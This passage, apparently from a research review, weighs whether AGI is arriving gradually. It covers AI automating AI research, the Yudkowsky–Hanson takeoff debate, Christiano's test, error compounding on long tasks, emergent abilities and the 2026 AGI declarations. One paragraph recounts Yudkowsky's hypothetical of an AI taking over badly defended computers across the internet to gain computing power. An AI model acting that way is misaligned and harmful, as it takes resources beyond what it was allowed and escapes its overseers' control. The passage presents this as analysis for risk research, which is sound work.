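This method avoids rewarding an agent for remembering a published answer. The judges are assessing a rival treatment of their own subject, so some may be harsh towards approaches they didn't choose, but they also know the subject's difficulties best. Together with Epoch's test, the study suggests that the engineering has become much easier to automate than the research it supports.

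*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, distinguishes tasks where success is easy to verify, on which agents now make good progress, from more open-ended research. This distinction explains much of the evidence. Faster code is easy to verify, and Claude was far better than skilled people at speeding code up. A mathematical proof is even easier to verify, since a computer can check every step, and agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. It is much harder to verify that a research question is worth a year's work.

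Even among tasks that a program can score, some improvements need newer ideas than others. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI method that made a piece of code used in AlphaFold more than 15% faster than the best human versions. The experts who set the task said its strategy was "similar to the current best humans, but executed better". The essay contrasts this with Muon, a new way of adjusting a model's parameters during training, which people invented in 2024. Muon cut the time needed to train a small language model in a public contest from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, a cut of about 21%. The percentages are similar, but Muon came from original research into how training works, while the faster code improved on what people were already doing.

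Anthropic describes a similar progression in its staff's careers. New employees carry out tasks that others specify, more experienced ones design their own approach to a goal, and the most senior decide which problems to work on. AI has moved quickly through the first stage and well into the second. If AGI requires a separate invention, which would break its continuity with today's systems, producing that invention would mostly be third-stage work. Evidence that AI writes nearly all the code therefore does little to show whether people will still have to supply it.

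### One model, used many times

The claim that AGI is forming out of specialised systems requires those systems to work together to drive the loop in which AI improves AI. If one general-purpose model does most of the work at every stage, AI may still be improving itself, but step 5 then supports a different claim.

At the leading companies, the second description fits much better. In the spreadsheet example, the same model can write the code, choose the next experiment, invent the data and grade the results. Anthropic's figures for code and for research both concern Claude, and Epoch tested a single model on the whole job. Specialised systems, such as AlphaChip and the programs that check answers, are also used, but they mostly do limited jobs for people or for the general model.

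A company could test this by removing each kind of system in turn. Without AlphaChip, Google's engineers would have to arrange chip components with other software, and the next chip might be slightly worse or later. Without its general-purpose model, Anthropic would lose the system that writes over 90% of its new code, and specialised systems could not do that work even in combination. When Drexler was writing in 2019, AI research already had specialised tools that searched for better network designs, but the cycle of using AI to improve AI was slow because people had to do nearly all the work between one tool and the next.

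A company may use several copies of one model, with one as a programmer, another as a reviewer and a third looking for security faults, each with its own instructions and tools. These copies are specialised agents in a sense, and their interaction may well add something, as it did for the agents that shared notes in AgentFugue. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and the companies' published figures don't separate the effect of this arrangement from that of the model itself. To measure the difference, a company could record which system did each of the sixty tasks on Epoch's list, then give the same total computation to one copy working alone and see how much slower the research became.

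Today's models help people build later ones, and this loop is the gradual-emergence view's best evidence of causation. Each generation mostly passes on code, data and methods to the next, and the company may train the new model from scratch. If the loop does lead to AGI, this evidence suggests the most likely path is a succession of general-purpose models, each doing more of the work of building the next.

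## Whether the change is gradual or sudden

Successive general-purpose models could approach AGI in many small steps, or one step could be far larger than the rest. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this on Hanson's blog in late 2008 and in person in June 2011. A book of their exchange, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, followed in 2013. Yudkowsky expected "foom", their word for a burst of self-improvement that quickly takes one AI far beyond human ability, while Hanson thought it unlikely.

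### Yudkowsky's case for a leap

Yudkowsky argues in *Hard Takeoff* (2008) that a system able to improve its own design differs in kind from its forerunners. Natural selection improved brains, but the process of selection did not itself improve. People then used their brains to build up knowledge, which grew much faster than brains had evolved, but they didn't use that knowledge to redesign their brains. An AI that rewrote its own design would also become better at making further improvements.

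He compares this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. At 5% a year, $100 becomes $350 after 50 years if the investor sets the interest aside, and about $1,147 if she buys more bonds with it. In the first case the gain is y = mt, where m is the rate of return and t is time. In the second, the rate of growth is proportional to the amount already there (dy/dt = my), so y grows as e^(mt).

Once an AI has closed this loop, Yudkowsky expects progress either to die out quickly or to explode. He thinks it is very unlikely to continue at a pace people could keep up with, because improvements would have to get harder at exactly the right rate.

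One reader replied, correctly, that the equation contains no line between fast and slow. Ability doubles in about 23 years if m is 3% a year and in 12 weeks if m is 300% a year, but every value in between is possible too. But Yudkowsky's claim is that speeds on a human timescale are a small part of the possible range, which is hard to judge without some estimate of the speed. Davidson and Houlden's estimates of how AI research responds to effort allow for both a runaway loop and one that slows down.

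Another reader suggested that people might add skills to an AI one at a time, so that the loop closed gradually. Yudkowsky expected the sharpest break when an AI could do AI theory as researchers do, well enough to rewrite the field's standard textbook. So far events look more like what the reader suggested, since AI writes most of the code at leading companies but has done much less of the original thinking. But this doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because AI may not have reached the point he described.

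His second argument is that general ability may need one missing part. Chimpanzees share about 95% of our DNA, by his figure, and their brains have much the same overall anatomy, yet they have no science. Yudkowsky thinks this "lightly suggests" a threshold, like a machine that becomes far more powerful when its last gear is added. He admits that evolution can't have added a missing gear, because every ancestor needed a working brain. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he guesses that better models of other individuals led to better models of oneself, and eventually to language and politics. Such a cascade of improvements could still look sudden from outside, but it weakens the case for a single missing part.

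People have proposed several abilities that AI may still lack. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* suggests flexible reasoning, which lets people apply what they learn in one field to another. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* emphasises learning on the job. AI companies currently pay for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. This training would be pointless if models could soon learn such skills at work, as new employees do.

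Learning on the job is probably the best candidate for a sudden change, because it would improve an AI at thousands of jobs at once. But it could arrive gradually. An agent that keeps notes already learns a little from its work, and it would learn a little more with better notes.

Yudkowsky's third argument is that an AI might suddenly gain far more computing power. He imagines an AI running on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make its planned improvements. It then takes over badly defended computers across the internet, or rents more. He compares this to adding uranium to a pile, which can pass a critical point even though the physics stays the same. After a thousand generations, a thousand neutrons will have all but disappeared if each releases 0.99 new ones on average, but there will be about 21 million if each releases 1.01.

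Yudkowsky also thought in 2008 that computer hardware had advanced far beyond AI theory, so powerful machines would already exist when someone found the right algorithm. That seems less true now that AI companies are short of chips. But if Byrnes is right that a simpler and much more capable design exists, and if it needs far less computation than language models do, companies could run it in the data centres they have already built for those models. The jump in capability could then be larger than Yudkowsky imagined.

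### Hanson's case for many small innovations

Hanson expected something more like the agricultural and industrial revolutions. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he expected various people to invent and improve technologies over decades or centuries, with each new technology giving others something to build on.

Hanson describes innovation as "lumpy" if a few big advances account for most of the progress. One new algorithm might make a program ten times faster overnight, or programmers might get the same speedup from thirty improvements of 8% each. He thinks progress through many small improvements is much more common, in software as in everything else.

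After the Go program AlphaGo beat a champion in 2016, Yudkowsky said this supported his side. Hanson replied in *How Different AGI Software* that a Go program is like a single firm's product, which one team can sometimes transform in secret. AGI would need to be competent at nearly all the mental work in an economy, a range of abilities more like a whole nation's. Nations grow more steadily than firms, he argued, because they combine the work of many teams, and a nation that stopped sharing ideas with others would mostly hurt itself. He therefore expected many firms to contribute to AGI, with none very far ahead. He said he might change his mind if a dataset of software projects showed that some kind of AI program gains more from big, general innovations than other software does.

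*What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) puts the chance that one AI suddenly grows and turns against people at much less than 1%. It argues that very large single advances are rare, as are advances that improve abilities broadly and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. An advance with all three properties should be rarer still. If each property occurred independently in one advance in ten, only one in a thousand would have all three. But the properties may not be independent, because a company with an unusually large and broad advance has more reason than usual to keep it secret.

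Reasoning models are a useful test of this. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), recalls that his team first became confident in mid-2023 that it could scale up the training of such models. OpenAI released the first one, o1-preview, in September 2024. One company therefore had a fairly secret innovation for over a year that would improve many abilities, and Epoch AI partly links the faster progress that began in late 2024 to reasoning models. Yudkowsky could reasonably count this in his favour. But the outcome is closer to Hanson's picture, because the innovation sped up progress rather than producing one enormous jump, and competitors such as DeepSeek had their own reasoning models within months. By late 2026, three companies had models scoring between 97% and 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

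### Lumps of work

Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), prompted by Drexler's report on AI services, distinguishes lumpy innovation from lumpy tasks. A task is lumpy if splitting it among several services would be very inefficient. Even if innovation is smooth, lumpy tasks could leave most of the world's work to a few very broad systems.

Hanson compares this fear to Marx and Engels's prediction that capitalism would merge firms into a few giants. Economists have since studied when a firm should make something itself rather than buy it. Making it tends to be better when the work needs close coordination with the firm's main decisions, or when a contract for it would be hard to write. Otherwise smaller firms tend to be more efficient, and most scholars no longer expect unregulated firms to become huge. Hanson complains that Drexler's critics ignored this history and treated AI as "a glorious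 new shiny unified thing".

Those critics included the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who thought deep learning had shown that training one system to do a whole job works better than dividing the job up by design. Shah agreed that services would come first, because structured methods tend to be available sooner and need less computing power, but he expected a single AGI to do better at most tasks once somebody could build one.

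Later developments have supported Shah more than Hanson on this point, since one language model now does work that used to need many separate systems. The analogy with firms may still explain which tasks are lumpy. A company can easily write a contract for translating a manual, so it can give that job to a separate service. A contract for the changing overall impression that Ngo needed for his essay would be much harder to write. Hanson seems to have been wrong about how lumpy tasks would be, but largely right so far about innovation.

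### Christiano's test

"Gradual" and "sudden" are vague, so in 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test. The change is gradual if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling starts.

World output takes about 23 years to double at 3% a year, roughly its recent growth rate. Doubling in four years needs growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year needs 100%. Christiano expected a four-year doubling before a one-year doubling because people can usually build a worse version of something before a better one, and a slightly worse AGI would still have an enormous effect on the economy. He accepted that nuclear weapons were a big exception.

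Christiano thought that the comparison with chimpanzees was the best argument for a sudden change. He answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill with technology, whereas developers are trying to make every AI system useful. Yudkowsky replied that a fairly small change to a brain still gave our ancestors a vast range of new abilities, and that developers might come across a similar change whatever they are aiming for.

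History gives some support to Christiano's view. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, applied a general form of the test to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. It looked for times when output doubled in some number of years without having previously doubled over a period four times as long. This apparently happened only between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, so even the Industrial Revolution was gradual by this standard.

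*A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a hypothetical case in which AI can replace people at any work, so total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose human output is 100 and AI output triples every year. In four years, AI output grows from about 1 to 100 and total output grows from about 101 to 200, which counts as a doubling if human output also grows a little. The next year, AI output reaches 300 and total output reaches 400, which is the first one-year doubling. The four-year doubling came first, so the change is slow by Christiano's test.

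If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, total output first doubles within a single year when AI output rises from 12.5 to 125. Total output grows by only about an eighth in the four years before that, so the change counts as fast under the test, even though AI output grows equally smoothly in both cases. The test therefore measures how quickly AI transforms the economy, not whether AI's abilities ever improve suddenly.

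The test can also give a "fast" result because the economy responds slowly to AI. If an AI designs a new drug in an afternoon, the trials may still take years. AI might become far more capable in those years, before the weaker versions have had time to double world output. Neither kind of doubling has happened as of 2026, so the test has no result yet.

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* uses a different measure, the time between AI being able to do 20% of the world's cognitive work and being able to do all of it. Assuming AGI arrives by 2100, it gives a 25% chance that this takes less than a year, 50% less than three years and 80% less than ten. How fast the change looks depends on the starting point. Measured from when AI can do 20% of AI research, the chance of reaching that endpoint within three years falls from 50% to 30%, because AI is likely to reach 20% in AI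 research earlier than in the rest of the economy.

### How small improvements produce sudden results

Suppose a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the task only 0.5% of the time, since 0.9⁵⁰ is about 0.005. At 99% per step, it will succeed about 60% of the time, so an improvement of nine percentage points per step turns an agent that almost always fails into one that usually succeeds.

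Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, express the same idea in terms of length. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, the longest task it can finish with probability s has about this many steps:

ln(s) / ln(p)

| Reliability per step | Success on a 50-step task | Length of task it finishes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 steps |
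| 95% | 8% | 14 steps |
| 98% | 36% | 34 steps |
| 99% | 61% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 95% | 693 steps |

Raising accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% would look like a tiny improvement on a test of single steps, but it makes the longest manageable task ten times as long. This is why Sinha and colleagues think tests of short tasks can give a false impression that progress is slowing.

The formula also shows how steady progress can lead to sudden success. METR found that the length of software task that leading models could finish half the time was doubling about every seven months. Under the formula, this requires the error rate per step to halve roughly every seven months. An agent that starts with a 10% error rate would then complete the 50-step task 0.5% of the time at first, 8% after seven months, 28% after 14 and 53% after 21. Someone who tried it only at the beginning and the end might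 well think it had improved suddenly.

But the formula assumes that every step is equally reliable and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues found that real models are more complicated. They gave models a list of words with a number beside each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of these, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts.

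The models became less reliable as the task went on, partly because the record of it grew longer and partly because that record contained their own mistakes. When the researchers planted more errors in the record, the models made more new ones, and using a larger model did not prevent this. Models that reasoned before answering were not affected by their earlier mistakes. Without writing out its reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps in one turn, while R1, its reasoning version, could complete more than 100. GPT-5 completed over 2,100 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. If GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet could finish tasks of those lengths half the time, the formula implies that they were about 99.97% and 99.84% reliable per step, so a difference of about an eighth of a percentage point made the manageable task almost five times as long.

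An agent that notices and corrects its mistakes can do much better than the formula predicts. Suppose it still gets 10% of steps wrong, but a checker catches nine in ten mistakes, never rejects a correct step, and makes the agent try again after each rejection. The final reliability per step is then 98.9%, and success on 50 steps rises from 0.5% to about 58%. Adding the checker causes a sudden improvement, even though the agent is no better at getting each step right on the first try.

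This matters for AGI because a lot of what people do involves long chains of steps. Running a shop for a year takes thousands of steps, and an AI could get steadily better at all of them while its shops kept failing, before quite suddenly starting to succeed. However, some jobs have shorter chains than others. An AI with a falling error rate would master those first, so each job might change abruptly while the whole economy changed gradually. General ability would appear all at once only if many different jobs became possible at about the same level of reliability, or depended on the same missing part.

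### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had a very similar argument about language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size and then improved rapidly. Wei and colleagues catalogued 137 such abilities.

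In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that these jumps might be a mirage created by the scoring. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument, a test that gives credit only for an exactly correct answer can show a sharp jump, while a smoother measure of the same models, such as the probability they give to each correct piece of text, improves steadily.

Krakauer and colleagues give scores of 1%, 8% and 80% for three models, from smallest to largest, at adding three-digit numbers. If an answer has four digits, a model must get all four right, and its mistakes are independent, these scores correspond to getting about 32%, 53% and 95% of individual digits right. The largest model had more than 13 times as many parameters as the next largest, so an improvement from 53% to 95% is not very surprising.

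*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) found the same effect in longer problems. Of the nineteen models tested, those trained with less than about 2 × 10²⁵ operations scored close to zero, and above that level scores rose sharply. The researchers used the weaker models' results to predict how the five best would do at each step. The predictions were accurate for every intermediate step and failed only for the last, which in one set of problems was a simple division. Because division is not a new ability, they suggest that the jump came from errors accumulating over the earlier steps.

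*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, instead of by size. Models of different sizes did about equally well on other tasks if they had the same loss, design and source of training text. On some tasks, performance started to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level, even with smooth scoring measures, so the scoring can't explain every threshold. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), adds that the link between loss and ability can break down when a task is unlike the training text.

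Berti and colleagues conclude that smooth measures remove some jumps but not all. One kind that remains appears when researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points. The results can fall into two groups, as if some of the models had acquired the ability and the rest had not. The average over many models can still rise gradually as the share in the first group grows.

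Even where scoring does create the jump, the jump may be what matters in practice. A tax return with 95% of its digits right is still wrong, and so is a proof in which only most of the steps are valid. Schaeffer's argument helps people who want to predict an ability, because they can watch the smoother measure, but it is much less reassuring for people affected by the results.

### A better orchestrator

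Networks of agents could have thresholds too. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network might become general quite suddenly if it got a smarter system for dividing up tasks and choosing tools for each part. People might install such a system, or it might arise more automatically.

A network might have agents that can do every kind of clerical work but still fail at most long jobs because its orchestrator sends one task in ten to the wrong agent. If a new orchestrator misdirects only one task in a hundred, the network can suddenly finish jobs it had almost never finished before.

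This can produce a large jump only if the present arrangement wastes a good deal of ability. There is some evidence that it does for single models. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* concludes, based on trials of different harnesses, that fairly simple improvements to them would make AI much more useful for very large tasks. Keeping Astra's reasoning between moves raised its score on ARC-AGI-3 by about 36 points without any change to the model. The evidence for teams is weaker. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, a strong orchestrator with weak workers did slightly worse than a weak orchestrator with strong workers, so better coordination may not help much when agents lack the necessary skills.

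A sudden change of this kind would still fit the gradual-emergence view, because the parts would survive and nobody would have to invent a new kind of system. A creation event could also be followed by slow change, if somebody invented the new kind of learner that Byrnes expects and it then needed ten years of development before it could do everything people can.

### What the trends show

Some scores have risen very quickly. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of its FrontierMath test in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the only problem that no AI had yet solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it was no longer hard enough to separate the best models.

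Steady progress could produce a rise from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months, even though the change seems sudden. The odds that a model solves a problem are 1 to 19 at 5% and about 41 to 1 at 97.6%. If the odds doubled every six weeks, the score would rise by this much in 14 months without a jump.

Broader measures of ability look steadier. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its internal index had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt. Epoch AI's index also rose in a straight line after its one acceleration in late 2024. An index that combines many tests will tend to rise smoothly even if models master individual tasks abruptly. But it would still show a very large jump in many abilities at once, which Yudkowsky's argument leads us to expect, and neither index has shown one.

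Forecasters have mostly been too cautious. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. The general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of prediction) underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, predicted that models would score only 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of the year, but they reached 94% by September.

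These errors show that progress was faster than people expected, but not that it was sudden, because steady progress can also surprise people who underestimate its speed. Fast progress also does not show that AGI is developing out of present systems. Byrnes could accept all these scores and still predict that language models will not become able to found and run a company.

Yudkowsky's view would be strongly supported if a single new idea raised a model's scores on many unrelated tasks far above the trend, without much more computing power, and competitors could not catch up for years. Hanson's view would be supported if AI mastered one long job after another, roughly in order of length and difficulty, and several companies got there at about the same time.

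Even steady progress might not feel gradual. *Core Assumptions About AGI Development* summarises a safety plan that assumes AI's general abilities won't make large jumps relative to the computing power and research effort used to develop them. If AI starts doing the research, that effort could grow very rapidly. Abilities could then rise smoothly with effort and still go from ordinary to extraordinary in a few months, leaving people very little time to notice problems and respond.

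### OpenAI's change of view

In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it used to see AGI as "a discontinuous moment" when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now expects the first AGI to be one of many systems, each somewhat more useful than the last.

OpenAI argues that if AGI will arrive in a single leap, developers can only prepare for it by treating weak systems as if they were much more powerful. The company did this in 2019, when it initially held back GPT-2 because it feared malicious uses. If progress is continuous, it says, developers can learn how to make the next system safe by watching how people use the current one. OpenAI therefore releases its systems step by step, which it thinks also gives society time to adapt.

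Most of this describes what follows if progress is continuous, and little of it is evidence that progress is continuous. The main evidence is that models have become steadily more useful over the years. They have, but Yudkowsky never denied that there would be useful systems before the leap. A company that earns money by releasing models also has an interest in the view that releasing them makes AI safer.

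The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, says in *A response to OpenAI's “How we think about safety and alignment”* that OpenAI's use of "continuous" is confusing, and asks what it means. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* objects more specifically that important phase changes can occur between one model and the next, after which the old precautions stop working. This could happen with long tasks, because a small drop in the error rate at each step can greatly raise the chance of completing all of them. A company might learn from a year of use that its agents can't carry out a 50-step cyberattack, and then release a model with a slightly lower error rate that can.

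OpenAI's more recent statements fit this worry. In September 2026, Pachocki wrote that the next few years were likely to bring "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude" than those of the three years since OpenAI's first results with reasoning models, in systems that would increasingly drive their own development. He may well have meant a series of large steps rather than a single leap. But OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* raises the possibility that the whole field should slow down to study AI more carefully as it gets closer to recursive self-improvement. This suggests that the company still thinks this stage could be more dangerous than the rest of AI development, and it is the same stage that worried Yudkowsky in 2008.

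## Whether the arrival of AGI can be dated

Until April 2026, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft depended partly on when AGI arrived. Both companies had money at stake, so they needed a way to settle the date.

### A contract that needed a date

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license some "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, whose commercial rights would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defined AGI by economically valuable work, but Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, points out that a contract needs a more concrete definition. He cites a report by The Information that the companies agreed on a financial test in 2023. Under this test, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum its earliest investors could claim.

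Profits are easier to measure than general intelligence, but they don't reliably indicate it. A company could earn $100 billion from a narrow system that places advertisements, and a machine that could do everything people can would earn nothing if its owner gave it away. Even the profit test might not have produced a clear date, because it depended on what the systems could earn rather than what they had earned.

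OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Fortune (2025) says Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so too early. On 28 October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced a new agreement under which an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration. Six months later the companies revised the agreement again, and Microsoft (2026) set out terms that no longer depended on AGI:

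| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Whether those rights are exclusive | Yes, until AGI | No |
| Where OpenAI can offer developers access to its models | Only on Microsoft's cloud, until AGI | On any cloud |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
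| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

The companies said the payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. Two months earlier, the companies had said the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged.

The panel could have given AGI an official date, but it would have been the date of the panel's decision. If the experts had voted in September, AGI would have arrived in September for the purposes of the contract, even if the system had already been general for a year. Similarly, a court can declare a missing sailor dead on a particular day without knowing when he died.

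The two companies also had opposite interests in when AGI was verified, because verification would have ended both OpenAI's payments, which gave it a reason to want an early date, and Microsoft's exclusive rights, which gave Microsoft a reason to want a late one. Fixed dates remove this conflict whether AGI is near, distant or already here. The revision is therefore good evidence that AGI was an awkward basis for payments, but hardly evidence about AI itself.

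It did make AGI easier to declare. Under the October agreement, OpenAI would have had to defend a declaration of AGI before a panel, and large payments depended on the result. By September 2026, the company's president could welcome reporters to "the AGI era" without affecting the contract.

### The declarations of 2026

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued that AI had already reached general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent artificial systems now exist. Chen and colleagues judge intelligence by what a system does and try to compare machines fairly with people. Johnson, writing for the University of California, connects the argument to Alan Turing's 1950 test of whether a machine could pass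 as a person in a written conversation.

Comparing the behaviour of people and language models can mislead if they acquire their abilities differently. An adult who passes a law exam can almost certainly also follow a recipe and notice when a friend is upset. A language model that gives the same answers may lack other such abilities. Its answers are evidence of legal ability, but they are weaker evidence of broad ability than a person's would be.

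Even if Chen and colleagues are right, their argument shows only that general intelligence arrived at some point before February 2026. Blaise Agüera y Arcas puts the arrival much earlier. According to Musser, Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay that AGI was already here because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas separates how general a system is from how good it is. In his view, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general although they could barely write.

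At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report that Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

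Brockman came closest to naming a standard in an interview he recorded before the launch, which Thompson (2026) published as *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. According to 卜's Chinese report on the interview, Brockman predicted that Astra, its predecessor or its successor would cross most people's threshold for AGI. This fits OpenAI's 2025 view that AGI would not arrive in a single moment. Under this standard, a polling company could date AGI to the day when more than half of the people it asked agreed that AGI existed. But this would date a change in opinion, which could come years before or after the change in AI.

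Other OpenAI executives were less willing to say that AGI had arrived. 吴 reports that shortly before the launch, Sam Altman, the chief executive, called AGI extremely vaguely defined and nearly dismissed it as an irrelevant marketing term. 虎嗅网 compares the answers of three OpenAI executives. One said AGI was 80% of the way there, another put its arrival at the end of the year, and Brockman said it had arrived as a spiritual concept.

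Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived", crediting Astra, which OpenAI had trained on 100,000 Nvidia chips (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). In the same post he promised 400,000 more (The Next Web, 2026, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*). He did not define AGI. He had already declared its arrival earlier that year, citing the popularity of agents such as OpenClaw (TechSpot, 2026), and if that declaration was correct, AGI came before Astra. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" (Forrester, *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*).

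Others thought something was still missing. Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. The AI researcher Joscha Bach said a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet. ARC Prize, whose games Astra had just mastered, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

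| Who | When AGI arrived | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas | With large language models | An open-ended range of tasks |
| Chen and colleagues | By February 2026 | Behaviour compared with that of people |
| Brockman | With Astra, the model before it or the one after | What most people would accept |
| Huang | By September 2026 | None given |
| ARC Prize | Not claimed | Learning any human skill as efficiently as people do |

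虎嗅网 argues that so much disagreement is a sign that AGI has not arrived, because the dispute would end if AI had crossed the threshold. But people can disagree about a word while agreeing about everything else. Astronomers knew Pluto's size and orbit well when they argued about whether it was a planet. Agüera y Arcas and Bach could agree on everything Astra can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

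### Astra and the proposed tests

AGI Society responded to Brockman and Huang by comparing Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. It found no generally accepted test of AGI among them.

Astra did well on several recent tests, but far from perfectly. OpenAI reported 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model can use a computer, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of complex professional tasks. On HLE, a set of expert-written questions, Astra scored 57.2% with tools. These scores can't show whether Astra is AGI unless somebody has decided what score an AGI must reach. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals, which real life often lacks.

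For some older proposals, there was no direct evidence about Astra. AGI Society could cite only earlier GPT models for Turing's test and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something its designers can't explain from its design. It also noted that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some other proposed aspects of general intelligence.

Several of the tests on its list would require more than a language model. In the Coffee Test, which comes from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to go into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Astra could not attempt this without a robot. That wouldn't matter if AGI means doing intellectual tasks, but it would under the definition Tomašev and colleagues use, since making coffee is something people routinely do. To pass the computer scientist Nils Nilsson's Employment Test, also on the list, machines must be able to do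 the jobs people do for a living. Machines can take over jobs one by one, so this test can date the arrival of AGI only if someone decides how many jobs are enough.

Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage did set a pass mark in advance. They listed ten varied tasks and said that doing at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence, and that Marcus had already helped develop another definition, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). That paper uses tests designed for people to score an AI system from 0% to 100%, and compares it with a well-educated adult. A system could match such an adult years before it could do eight of Marcus and Brundage's tasks.

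Small changes to a test, or to the reliability it requires, can move the date of AGI's arrival a long way. With a pass mark of 90%, Astra would pass ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's adapter but fail in the standard harness. 虎嗅网 reports that the length of task AI could complete alone fell from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rose from 50% to 80%. That is about a tenfold difference, or 3.4 doublings. If the manageable length doubles every seven months, AI will reach 12 hours at the stricter standard almost two years after it did at the looser one.

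### Recognising a general network

A network of agents is harder to test than one model, because its members change and it may have no single owner. Tomašev and colleagues accept that patchwork AGI "may lack a clear moment of arrival" and might go unrecognised at first. They would look for a network that routinely solves tasks none of its agents can solve alone, in enough different domains to count as general. They would also examine which agents exchange messages, to see whether a stable, very active group is becoming an "intelligence core".

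To measure whether general ability belongs to a network of AI systems or to one of its members, researchers could start by dividing intellectual work into ten domains, such as mathematics, language and planning, and setting a pass mark in each that an ordinary adult would reach. They might count a system as general if it passes all ten. They would test the network in every domain, then test each member alone with the same tools and as much computation as the whole network used. If the network passes all ten and no member passes more than six, the general ability belongs to the network. If one member passes all ten, that member is already an AGI and the network is not a patchwork.

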